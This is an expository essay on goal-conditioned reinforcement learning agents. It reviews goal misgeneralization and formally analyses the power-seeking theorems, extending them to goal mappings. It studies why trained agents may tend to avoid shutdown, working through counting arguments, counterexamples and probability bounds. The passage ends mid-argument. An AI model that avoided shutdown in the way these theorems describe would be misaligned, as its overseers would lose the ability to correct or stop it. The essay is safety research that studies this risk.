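# Training-compatible goal mappings and what they predict about power-seeking in goal-conditioned agents

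## What is a goal-conditioned agent, and why is its real objective uncertain?

A goal-conditioned agent is an artificial agent that receives its goal as an input. The same trained system can fetch a cup or open a drawer, depending on the *goal input* its operators give it, which may be a target state, an image or a written instruction. The agent may pursue a different objective from the one the input specifies. Its *goal mapping*, h, is the function from each goal input g to the objective the agent actually pursues, h(g). Designers hope to produce the *intended mapping*, under which the agent pursues the specified objective. But training shows only that the agent acted correctly for the goal inputs and situations it encountered, and a great many mappings can fit that record while leading to different behaviour outside it.

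This uncertainty matters for the debate in AI safety about whether advanced agents would resist shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that an agent with a single learned goal, drawn at random from the goals that fit its training, will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their theorem does not directly cover a goal-conditioned agent, which has a learned objective for every goal input it can receive, so the unknown is a function from goal inputs to objectives.

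### States, actions and rewards

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. In a simple example, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid of squares with a red key in the top right corner. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. As long as the key never moves, the agent's position is enough to describe the situation, so there are 25 states. The *actions* are moving one square up, down, left or right, and staying put. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *reward* is a number the designers attach to what happens, here 1 for reaching the key and 0 for anything else. An *episode* is one run of the task, which ends when the agent reaches the key.

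The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the standard set-up, which Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, lay out, the agent tries to maximise its expected *return*, the discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An agent starting in the bottom left corner needs eight steps to reach the key and collects its reward on the eighth, for a return of γ⁷. With γ = 0.9 the return is 0.48, and a detour of two steps lowers it to 0.39. With γ = 0.99 the returns are 0.93 and 0.91, so an agent with a high discount factor loses little by waiting. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. There can be more than one optimal policy. Here, seventy shortest routes join the two corners, and all of them earn the same return.

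### The goal as an input

Now suppose there is also a blue ball in the top left corner and a green box in the bottom right, and the designers send one of three signals at the start of each episode: "red key", "blue ball" or "green box". The signal stays fixed until the episode ends. The policy takes both the state and this signal, called the goal input, and the reward depends on the goal input as well. Under "red key", only the key gives reward.

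This arrangement is appealing because learning about one goal can help with another. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single network to estimate the return available from any state under any goal. They pictured the problem as a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. An agent sees only a small subset of the combinations, so most of the table is blank and the network has to fill it in. In a four-room maze, they trained the network only on goals in three rooms, and its estimates were good enough to guide an agent to goals in the fourth.

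Two years later Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed the problem that an agent that never reaches its goal gets no reward to learn from. In their example, a hockey player's shot misses to the right of the net, but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method stores each episode a second time, replacing the original goal with one the agent did achieve. On a toy task of flipping bits in a string to match a target, a standard algorithm could handle strings of up to 13 bits without this relabelling and up to 50 with it.

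In their robot-arm experiments, the goal input was a point in space where an object should end up, which is hard to misread. A picture or a phrase is much easier to misread because it has several features and the designers care about only some of them.

### Goal misgeneralization

The best-known evidence that a correct reward can produce the wrong objective comes from agents with one fixed task and no goal input. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally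 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This pattern is called *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations after training with correct rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from a loss of skill, using an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck when its visual input was turned upside down. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, it navigated as well as before but followed the partner and incurred repeated penalties. The reward was correct, so this differs from the more familiar case of an agent exploiting a badly designed reward.

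Shah and colleagues require only that an agent's behaviour fit the pursuit of some goal, whether or not its network contains a representation of that goal. They note that several goals may fit the same behaviour. In the game CoinRun, for example, Krakovna and Kramar point out that "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the training. The second goal could mean either moving in a particular direction or reaching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, but the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the two components had learned different proxies for the coin.

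Which stand-in goal an agent learns depends on more than the training record. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on crosses, rings and other coloured shapes, then offered them pairs of objects, many of them new. Shape tended to guide these agents more than colour, which the researchers attribute to the type of network they used. A single score per object was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, which gives some support to saying that the agents have an objective in situations that training never covered.

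Changes to training can reduce goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), misgeneralization can arise when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when training approximately minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best possible score. Existing methods that aim to minimise this shortfall did better in gridworld tests, though they did not always find policies that came close to the minimum.

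### What "red key" might mean to the agent

Suppose training has gone perfectly in the room of 25 squares. When told "red key", the agent walks to the top right corner by a shortest route, and it does equally well with the ball and the box. But in training, the red object was always the key, and it was always in the top right corner.

The agent's possible objectives would lead it to act differently in a new room. The agent starts in the centre, one step from a red ball and two steps from a blue key. A red key is four steps away in the bottom left corner, and the top right corner is empty. The agent receives the signal "red key".

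| What the agent pursues when told "red key" | Where it goes in training | Where it goes in the new room |
|---|---|---|
| The red key (intended) | Top right corner | The red key, bottom left |
| An object of that colour | Top right corner | The red ball |
| An object of that shape | Top right corner | The blue key |
| The place where it usually lies | Top right corner | The empty top right corner |

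Each row is one possible value of h("red key"), and the other two goal inputs have the same four readings. Training doesn't require the agent to read all three inputs by the same rule, so these readings alone yield 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 mappings, including the intended one. All 64 are *training-compatible*, meaning roughly that the agent's training behaviour is optimal under each. There are 345,000 ways to place the same three objects and the agent in the room, if the agent may share a square with an object. Training keeps the objects in fixed corners, so it covers only 25 of these arrangements. Moving the objects would reveal an agent that interprets goals by location. To find out whether an agent goes by colour or shape, a tester needs objects that weren't in training.

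Training does exclude a mapping that ignores the signal. An agent that always went to the key would fail whenever the designers asked for the ball. Training excludes this mapping only because all three requests occur in the same room. If each request had come with its own room, the agent could have inferred its task from the room without using the signal.

Robots trained to follow instructions show both faults. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements, and LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for them. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that success rates above 90% on the standard tasks nearly collapsed when an object was moved. When the salad dressing was removed from the scene, the arm still closed on the spot where the bottle usually stood. It made almost the same movement when the instruction was a string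 of random letters. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object in the scene, and the models nearly always acted on the original instruction.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, identified which fault each model had by recording where the gripper first closed. When the requested object had swapped places with another, five of six models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the object's old location, and the sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. That test cannot show whether the arm was following the instruction or the scene, because either would lead it to the same location. So the researchers also kept the scene as it was and asked for a different object. Three models went to the location from the scene's original task, whatever the instruction. The other three, including π0.5, mostly went to where the newly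 requested object had been in training, which is the fault in the last row of the table.

π0.5 is the most instructive of the six. Its internal attention to the object's name followed the object to its new position, and still the arm usually went to the old one. Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction influences movement. By a stricter count the unaltered model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the route that passes through the image cut this to 0, and blocking the direct route from words to action raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, with 199 successes in 200. Finding that a network has located the right object therefore does not establish that it is pursuing that object.

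These robots learned by copying demonstrations, without rewards, and it is debatable whether they pursue goals at all. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) raises the possibility that such a model blends stored movements triggered by the visual scene. An arm closing on empty air looks more like replay than like the CoinRun agent's navigation around obstacles. The robots are good evidence that a model can succeed in training despite linking instructions to the wrong behaviour, but weaker evidence that an objective produces that behaviour.

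### What can training compatibility predict?

An observer who knows the environment and the full training record, but nothing about the network's tendencies, can say very little about where the agent will go at deployment when told "red key", because the four readings send it to four different squares. A firmer prediction requires an assumption about which compatible mappings training tends to produce. Krakovna and Kramar assume, for a single goal, that every compatible mapping is equally likely. The maze experiments give reason to doubt that this holds for real learners, since agents favoured colour in one study and shape in the other.

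The observer may have more success predicting whether the agent will avoid being switched off than predicting where it will go. Suppose the new room also has a square that permanently switches the agent off and gives no reward. Under any of the four readings, the agent does worse by stepping on that square, because each reading rewards the agent only while it is running. The agent would therefore avoid the square under all four readings, even though its destination differs between them. It is harder to tell whether this also holds for most compatible mappings, including those that assign a high reward to the switched-off state.

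### Power-seeking in the narrow sense

Avoiding the switch is the standard example of *power-seeking* in the mathematical literature, where the term has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it in a state s, they average over many possible reward functions R:

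POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the best return obtainable from s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent doesn't control, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay put or settle in one neighbouring state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. In the room of 25 squares, power approaches 25/26 when episodes never end and γ is close to 1.

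One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power, which in practice means keeping more outcomes reachable. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) similarly counts moving towards the larger set of outcomes as power-seeking, because a dead agent has no options left.

Here, "power-seeking" refers only to an agent's options within its environment, so a prediction that an agent will avoid shutdown is a prediction about which of its own options it keeps open. Turner and colleagues raise the possibility that power-seeking agents might gain power over humans, but their theorems concern only the agent's own options. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would help with many goals. An agent may have other aims that hold it back,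 much as most people who could use more money do not rob banks. Thorstad also notes that seeking some power is far from seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently, and that an agent could seek power in the defined sense to benefit humanity or save the whales.

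## How does the argument work for an agent with one learned goal?

An agent will choose to shut down if its goal assigns enough reward to being switched off. Such goals are possible, so the published argument concerns how common they are. For each goal that favours shutdown, one can construct several that favour staying on by assigning the same reward values to different states.

### The count in Pac-Man

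The simplest version comes from Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In the video game Pac-Man, a character moves through a maze and dies if a ghost catches it. Suppose the game has only three possible endings. If the character goes left, the ghost kills it at once. If it goes right, it survives and finishes with either a cherry or an apple. The agent attaches a utility, or value, to each ending and picks the ending with the highest one. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0:

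| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survival (cherry) |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survival (apple) |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survival (cherry) |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survival (apple) |

Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's turns the first row into the second, and swapping it with the apple's turns the first row into the third. The same two swaps turn the fourth row into the fifth and sixth. Each row in which death is best therefore has two counterparts in which survival is best, and the two sets of counterparts don't overlap. Any three different values would give the same result, with survival best in four rows and death best in two.

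The count does not require an agent that maximises utility. An agent that minimised utility would die only in the two rows where the ghost is worth 0. An agent that chose randomly but strongly favoured better endings would be more likely to survive than to die in four of the six rows.

### Orbits and retargetability

The six rows make up an *orbit*, the set of all reward functions obtained from one reward function by reassigning its values among the states. A reward function that gives ten states ten different values has an orbit of 3,628,800 reward functions. If only some reward functions are admissible, for instance because the others do not fit the agent's training, the count covers only the admissible members of each orbit.

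Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure *retargetable* from one set of options, A, to another, B, if permuting its reward values can move its choice from A to B. It is *n-fold retargetable* if each orbit has n permutations that meet three conditions whenever they act on an admissible reward function that favours A:

1. Each permutation produces a reward function that favours B.
2. Each permutation produces a reward function that is still admissible.
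3. Two different permutations never produce the same reward function, even if they start from different ones.

The theorem states that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit the admissible reward functions favouring B outnumber those favouring A by at least n to 1. To prove this, suppose that k members of an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into k members that favour B. By the third condition these n sets don't overlap, so at least n × k members favour B. At most 1/(n + 1) of the orbit can therefore favour A, and the rest either favour B or are indifferent. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 and exactly a third of the orbit favours death.

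Turner and colleagues had proved the one-to-one version and conjectured that a larger set of options would produce a larger majority. The newer theorem confirms the conjecture and extends the result to procedures that are far from optimal.

But retargetability requires some competence. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring a temple full of traps, an older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room. Turner and Tadepalli point out that no reassignment of rewards among the treasures would change that, so the algorithm isn't retargetable towards leaving. They expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable, because such algorithms can find and reach more outcomes.

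An orbit is also a set of possible goals, but an agent acts on the goal it has. Thorstad raises this objection to the whole approach, arguing that we can't directly infer what an agent will do from the permutations of its values. To predict behavior from the orbit, we need some account of which goals training produces.

### Restricting the count to goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar supply such an account by admitting only goals that are compatible with training. They divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action in each visited state is optimal. A compatible goal need not match the rewards the designers gave. For example, doubling every reward leaves a goal compatible, and a goal that assigns 0 to every state is always compatible because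 it makes every action equally good.

The agent then enters a *shutdown setting*, starting in a state it has never visited. One action leads with certainty to a terminal state, where the agent collects that state's reward once and the episode ends. The other actions keep the agent running. The agent can't reach any state from training from this state, and no state has a negative reward.

The argument depends on the difference between collecting a reward once and collecting it repeatedly. A *recurrent state* is one to which some policy returns with certainty, such as a square where the agent can stand still. Suppose the agent heads for a recurrent state and keeps returning to it. The *expected discounted visit count*, V, measures how much those visits are worth compared with a single visit on the next step:

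V = average of (x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …)

Here xₜ is 1 if the agent is in the recurrent state at step t and 0 otherwise. If that state's reward is b, this policy earns a return of at least b × V, because the other states it visits can only add to the return.

Take a compatible goal for which shutdown is strictly the best choice. Let a be the reward of the shutdown state and b the reward of a recurrent state whose V is greater than 1.

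- Before the swap, shutdown earns a and the recurrent state earns at least b × V. Shutdown is better, so a is greater than b × V, and therefore greater than b.
- After the two states swap rewards, shutdown earns only b. The recurrent state now earns at least a × V, which is more than a, which in turn is more than b.

After the swap, shutting down is no longer optimal. If n reachable recurrent states have a V greater than 1, there are n such swaps, which meets the first condition for retargetability. The third condition also holds, because a swap gives the recurrent state involved the highest reward among the shutdown state and the n recurrent states, so swaps with different states can't lead to the same goal. Krakovna and Kramar treat the second condition, that the new goal is still compatible, as trivial, because a swap changes only the rewards of unvisited states.

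The conclusion is that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown. If training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal, the agent avoids shutdown with at least that probability. Strictly, the fraction includes goals that leave the agent indifferent to shutdown. For example, a goal that assigns 0 reward everywhere gives the agent no reason to stay on, and swapping its rewards produces the same goal.

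### How patient the agent has to be

A recurrent state counts towards n only if V is greater than 1, which depends on the discount factor γ. For a state that the agent can enter on its next step and stay in forever, V is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is greater than 1 for any positive discount factor.

More distant states demand more patience. Suppose the agent first reaches a state at step 5 and can return to it only every second step. It is there at steps 5, 7, 9 and so on, which gives

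V = γ⁴ + γ⁶ + γ⁸ + … = γ⁴/(1 − γ²)

V is greater than 1 when γ⁴ + γ² is greater than 1. This requires γ² to be above (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, so γ must be above about 0.786. At γ = 0.7, V is 0.47, and a single reward at shutdown would be worth more than all the visits together. At γ = 0.9, V is 3.45.

As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit for every recurrent state, so all the reachable ones count when γ is close enough to 1. In a new room of 25 squares where the agent can stand still on any square, the farthest square is at most eight steps away and counts once γ is above about 0.8. At γ = 0.9, all 25 squares count, so at most 1 in 26 goals in each orbit can favour an added shutdown action.

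Krakovna and Kramar assume in their proof that some policy is certain to reach the recurrent state. This is stronger than the usual requirement of a positive probability, and the argument does not need it. If the agent has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a state on the next step, and can stay there forever once it arrives, V is 0.1/(1 − γ). V still grows without limit as γ approaches 1, although γ must now be above 0.9 for the state to count.

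### Three states and a switch

The bound can be far above the actual share of goals that favour shutdown. Suppose the agent has four actions in the new state. One shuts it down, and each of the others leads to a different state where it can stay forever. With γ = 0.9, staying in a state forever is worth ten times its reward. All three states count, so n is 3 and, by the theorem, at most 1/4 of the goals favour shutdown.

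Now suppose that the four rewards are independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times each of the other three. If the shutdown reward is x, each of the others has a probability of x/10 of being small enough, so the probability for all three is (x/10)³. Averaging over x gives

(0.1)³ × 1/4 = 0.00025

The agent accepts shutdown under only one goal in 4,000, a thousandth of what the bound allows. For n such states, the fraction is (1 − γ)ⁿ/(n + 1). With three states, a less patient agent with γ = 0.5 would accept shutdown under about 3% of goals.

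The difference arises because shutdown can be best only in an orbit whose largest reward is more than ten times its second largest. Only one in a thousand random sets of four rewards meets this condition, and even then shutdown is best only in the quarter of arrangements that assign it the largest reward.

Some goals reach the bound. If one of the four states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the orbit has four members, and the agent accepts shutdown under exactly one of them. The reward for reaching the red key has the same form, since it is 1 at the key and 0 elsewhere. An agent whose possible goals each reward a single outcome would accept shutdown far more often than one whose goals spread reward across many outcomes.

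### A step that can fail

Swapping rewards on unvisited states does not always preserve compatibility. An optimal action must do at least as well as every alternative, including those the agent never tried. If an untried action leads from a visited state to an unvisited one, the rewards of unvisited states affect whether the agent's training behaviour was optimal. A small counterexample, which does not come from the published papers, shows how this can make the theorem fail.

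An agent starts each training episode in a workshop, where it can do its job or open a door. Doing the job leads to a "done" state and ends the episode. The agent always does its job, so it never sees the hallway behind the door. From the hallway it could shut itself down or enter a garden and stay there forever, but it could not return to the workshop. The discount factor is 0.9.

At deployment, the agent starts in the hallway. This setting satisfies all of Krakovna and Kramar's conditions. The garden is one recurrent state with a V of 10, so in each orbit, at least as many compatible goals should favour the garden as favour shutdown.

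One possible goal assigns 1 to the done state, 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to everything else. In the workshop, doing the job earns 1, while opening the door and then shutting down earns only 0.9 because the reward comes one step later. The goal is compatible because doing the job is optimal there, but in the hallway it favours shutdown.

If the rewards of the shutdown state and the garden are swapped, opening the door and settling in the garden would earn 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 1 for doing the job. An agent with this goal would have opened the door in training, so the swapped goal is incompatible with training and can't be counted as one the agent might have learned.

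The rest of the orbit doesn't make up for the loss. There are ten ways to place two 1s and three 0s on the five states, and only three are compatible:

| States with a reward of 1 | What the agent prefers in the hallway |
|---|---|
| Done, shutdown | Shutdown |
| Done, workshop | Indifferent |
| Done, hallway | Indifferent |

One compatible goal favours shutdown and none favours the garden, contrary to the theorem.

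The effect is also large for random rewards. If all five rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown beats the garden for 5% of all goals, but for almost 50% of the goals compatible with always doing the job. The agent's training behaviour is evidence about how it values the outcomes behind the door. An agent that valued the garden even slightly would have gone there, whereas one that valued the shutdown state would often have found the job just as rewarding.

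We can repair the proof by assuming that no sequence of actions, tried or untried, leads from a visited state to the shutdown state or to any of the recurrent states used in the swaps. The rewards of those states then don't affect which action is best in any visited state, so swapping these rewards leaves compatibility unchanged. One theorem by Turner and colleagues similarly requires that the agent can reach the states that follow the two compared actions only by taking one of those actions.

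With this repair, the theorem applies only if the new state can't be reached from training, because the new state leads to shutdown. CoinRun meets this condition. An agent in a level with the coin at the far end can't walk into a level with the coin somewhere else, so the researchers have to put it there. The repaired theorem doesn't cover an agent that could have reached the new state during training but never did.

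### The full list of assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions: a learned goal, a random choice among compatible goals, finitely many states and actions, rewards that are never negative, a high discount factor, and a new state from which the agent cannot reach any training state. The proof also relies on several conditions from their definitions or from the repair.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
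|---|---|
| The agent has learned a goal that a reward function over states can describe | There may be no reward values to swap |
| The agent acts optimally for that goal, in training and afterwards | It may shut down by mistake, or fail to reach the states that make staying on worthwhile |
| There are finitely many states and actions | The orbits may be infinite, so counting their members no longer works |
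| Training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal | A majority of goals need not be a majority of the goals that agents learn |
| No reward is negative | If every state has the same negative reward, shutting down at once cuts the losses, and no swap changes that |
| The discount factor is high enough that V exceeds 1 for at least one reachable recurrent state | A single payment at shutdown may be worth more than every later visit |
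| Shutdown is certain, and its reward comes only once | A shutdown state that paid repeatedly could still beat a distant recurrent state after the swap |
| No training state is reachable from the new state | Some recurrent states may be ones the agent visited, and training constrains their rewards |
| No state used in a swap is reachable from a training state | The swapped goal may no longer fit the training |

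Several of these are choices about how to describe the environment. For example, Turner and colleagues model a terminal state as one the agent occupies forever, so its reward repeats.

### What "equally likely" means

The assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely is incomplete. Rewards can take any value on a continuous scale, so there are infinitely many compatible goals, and they cannot all have the same positive probability. The assumption also needs a limit on the range of rewards, because doubling every reward keeps a goal compatible. Without that limit, the compatible set is unbounded, and no uniform probability distribution exists over it.

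In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) notes that Krakovna and Kramar do not settle on a precise version. Thorstad suggests bounding the rewards and rounding them to a finite set of levels, but adds that a probability measure over continuous rewards would often work as well.

These options can lead to very different results. Suppose the earlier agent, with three states it can hold forever, has rewards that are each either 0 or 1. One of the 16 equally likely combinations favours shutdown, which is 6.25%. With eleven reward levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the share falls to about 0.07%, and with continuous rewards it is 0.025%. All three draws are uniform, but shutdown is 250 times as likely under the first as under the last.

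The bound of 1/(n + 1) is the same in all three cases because it requires only that each goal favouring shutdown is exactly as likely as each of its n swapped versions, which is a weaker condition than a uniform draw. Let p be the total probability of the goals that favour shutdown. Each swap turns them into a separate set of goals that avoid shutdown, also with total probability p. The n + 1 sets do not overlap, so (n + 1) × p can't be more than 1.

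Turner and colleagues acknowledge that when they say "most", they count every member of an orbit equally, although some members may be more likely to arise in practice. Thorstad rejects this equal weighting for today's leading agents, which apply what they have learned to similar situations.

Modestly unequal weights can weaken the bound considerably without eliminating it. If each swapped goal is at least q times as likely as the original, then by the same reasoning the probability of accepting shutdown is at most 1/(1 + nq). With q = 1/10, this limit rises from 25% to 77% for three recurrent states, and from 4% to 29% for 25 recurrent states. A large number of alternatives can therefore partly offset a training bias towards accepting shutdown.

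## What changes when the unknown is a whole mapping?

Krakovna and Kramar count single goals, so extending their argument to a goal-conditioned agent means counting goal mappings instead. The extension below is a new derivation from their theorem, though some of its steps closely resemble published results.

### Which mappings are compatible?

A goal mapping h assigns a reward function h(g) to each goal input g. For a state s, h(g)(s) is the reward the agent attaches to s when its goal input is g. The training record lists every pair (s, g) that occurred in training, along with the action the trained agent takes there. A mapping is *training-compatible* if, for every pair (s, g) in the record, the recorded action is optimal in s under h(g).

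The record contains only pairs of states and goal inputs that the agent met together, so a pair can be new even when its state and goal input are both familiar. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) tests such pairs with an agent that carries boxes around a grid. In training, the agent has to move the boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter, while in the test it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With enough training, the agent has seen every starting arrangement and every goal arrangement, but never the test's combinations of the two. Agents could solve some of these tasks, although their performance fell rapidly as the number of boxes grew.

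*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) calls success on such pairs *combinatorial generalisation*. One way to improve it is to train on more pairs. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) trained agents to copy recorded short trips through mazes and then tested them on longer trips. Ordinary copying succeeded 31% of the time on average. The rate rose to 79% when a generative model supplied extra goals that the agent could have reached by joining several recorded trips together.

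### One larger process

The single-goal theorem applies to an environment with states, actions and one reward function. To use it here, treat each pair (s, g) as a single state of a larger environment. An action changes the first half of the pair as it would in the original environment, and the second half stays the same:

P((s′, g) | (s, g), a) = P(s′ | s, a)

The probability of moving to a pair with a different goal input is 0. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) describes goal-conditioned learning for robots in the same way. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general version. Each episode has a fixed "context" that can change both the rewards and the effects of actions, and the agent trains on only some of the contexts.

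Combining each of the room's 25 squares with each of the three goal inputs gives an environment of 75 pairs, like three copies of the room with no door between them. An agent that starts an episode in the "red key" copy stays there until the episode ends.

A goal mapping h assigns one number, h(g)(s), to each of the 75 pairs (s, g), so it is a single reward function on this larger environment. Conversely, any reward function on the larger environment defines a goal mapping. An action is optimal in the pair (s, g) exactly when it is optimal in s under h(g), because the agent can't leave the copy it is in. The training-compatible mappings are therefore the training-compatible reward functions of the larger environment, and the single-goal theorem applies to them without a new proof.

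### A new goal input makes every state new

The repaired theorem requires that the agent can't reach the new state from any training state, and can't get back to a training state from the new one. Krakovna and Kramar require only the second condition. They describe even this as a significant distributional shift, and hoped that later work would relax it.

A goal input that never occurred in training automatically provides the full separation, because every state-goal pair in its copy of the environment is new and no action leads into or out of that copy. This holds even when the agent is in the room where it was trained, beside a switch it has often passed.

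This removes the workshop and hallway counterexample, in which one compatible goal favoured shutdown and none favoured the garden. Suppose every training episode used the input "do the job", and the agent is in the hallway when it first receives the input "inspect". Its refusal to open the door is evidence about h("do the job") but not about h("inspect"), so all ten ways to place the two rewards are now compatible. Four favour the garden, three favour shutdown and three leave the agent indifferent, as the theorem requires.

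The argument depends on the goal input staying fixed throughout an episode. If operators could change it partway through, the agent could move from the new copy into one it had trained in, and the two would no longer be separate. The theorem's other assumptions still apply.

### Three kinds of deployment

An agent may meet a new state, a new goal input or both.

| Situation at deployment | What training reveals about h(g) | Does the theorem apply? |
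|---|---|---|
| Trained goal input, new state | It restricts h(g) through the agent's earlier choices | Only if the new state is cut off from training |
| New goal input, familiar state | Nothing | Yes, if there is a shutdown setting |
| New goal input, new state | Nothing | Yes, if there is a shutdown setting |

When the goal input is one used in training, the problem is the same as for a single-goal agent, and the separation can easily fail. In the box-moving test, the agent can move the boxes to the diagonal quarter through an adjacent one. Once the boxes are in the adjacent quarter, the agent is in a situation it met in training with the same goal. A training pair is therefore reachable from the new pair, so the theorem doesn't cover this case.

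When the goal input is new, the room's familiarity doesn't affect the count, but it may affect the agent's competence. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that must find otters. In its training zoos, it can find them by reading a map, which works every time, or by peeking through windows, which works 95% of the time, so it learns to read the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map and enter the wrong enclosure, even though it is still looking for otters. An agent in a familiar room is more likely to know where its actions lead, so the assumption that it acts optimally is easier to accept there.

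### Training on one goal reveals nothing about another

Each condition for compatibility involves only one goal input. To check a mapping, we can check h("red key") against the "red key" episodes, h("blue ball") against the "blue ball" episodes, and so on. If nothing else restricts the mapping, the set of compatible mappings is a product:

C = C(g₁) × C(g₂) × … × C(gₘ)

Here C(g) is the set of reward functions that fit the training episodes with goal input g. If g never occurred in training, C(g) contains every admissible reward function.

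The 64 mappings in the room of 25 squares have this form, with four readings for each of the three inputs. Suppose further training with "red key" rules out every reading of it except the intended one, leaving 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 mappings. Each reading of "blue ball" occurs in four of those 16, so its probability under a uniform draw is still 25%, and an observer has learned nothing about how the agent reads "blue ball".

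*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) contains the closest published result, a corollary about a learner that meets a series of problems, each with its own unknown function. Even if the learner discovers the whole function for every problem it meets, all possible functions for the next problem remain equally common among the sequences of functions that fit its experience. If we read "problem" as goal input and "function" as reward function, this is the product result for an unused input. Training a goal-conditioned agent usually reveals less, because it narrows down h(g) for the inputs it uses without fully determining it.

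### Five goals drawn independently

Suppose an agent receives five new goal inputs, and under each one it faces a shutdown setting with three recurrent states that count, so n is 3. By the single-goal theorem, it avoids shutdown under each input with probability at least 3/4, so the expected share of inputs under which it avoids shutdown is also at least 3/4. As before, "avoids" includes being indifferent, and the agent "accepts" shutdown only if shutdown is strictly best.

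The product structure also limits how often the agent accepts shutdown under all five. Take any mapping that does so. For each input, either leave the rewards alone or swap the shutdown state's reward with that of one of the three recurrent states. There are four options for each input and

4⁵ = 1,024

combinations, each of which produces a different mapping. Only the combination that leaves everything alone still accepts shutdown under all five inputs. Two different starting mappings never lead to the same result, for the same reason as in the single-goal proof. The chance that the agent accepts shutdown under all five is therefore at most 1/1024, or about 0.1%.

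The agent reaches this limit if each objective rewards one of the four outcomes and ignores the rest. It then accepts shutdown under each input with probability exactly 1/4. This gives it a 24% chance of avoiding shutdown under all five inputs and a 40% chance of accepting it under exactly one. On this account, an agent could easily accept shutdown under some inputs, but is very unlikely to accept it under all five.

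### One permutation for all the goals

The 1/1024 figure requires that we can swap rewards under one goal input without changing the others. For a more cautious count, we swap the rewards of the same two states under every new input. For example, if we swap the rewards of the shutdown state and a garden under "inspect", we also swap them under "clean". The definition of retargetability in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* permits either kind of swap if it meets the three conditions.

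The bound still holds for each input separately. If h("inspect") favours shutdown, each of the n shared swaps changes it to an objective that avoids shutdown, whatever the swap does to h("clean"). The n new mappings are distinct because they assign different objectives to "inspect". So at most 1/(n + 1) of the mappings in each shared orbit favour shutdown under "inspect", and the same holds for "clean".

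A counterexample with only two inputs shows that the joint bound no longer holds. The four possible outcomes are shutdown and staying forever in one of three rooms, and each objective gives a reward of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others.

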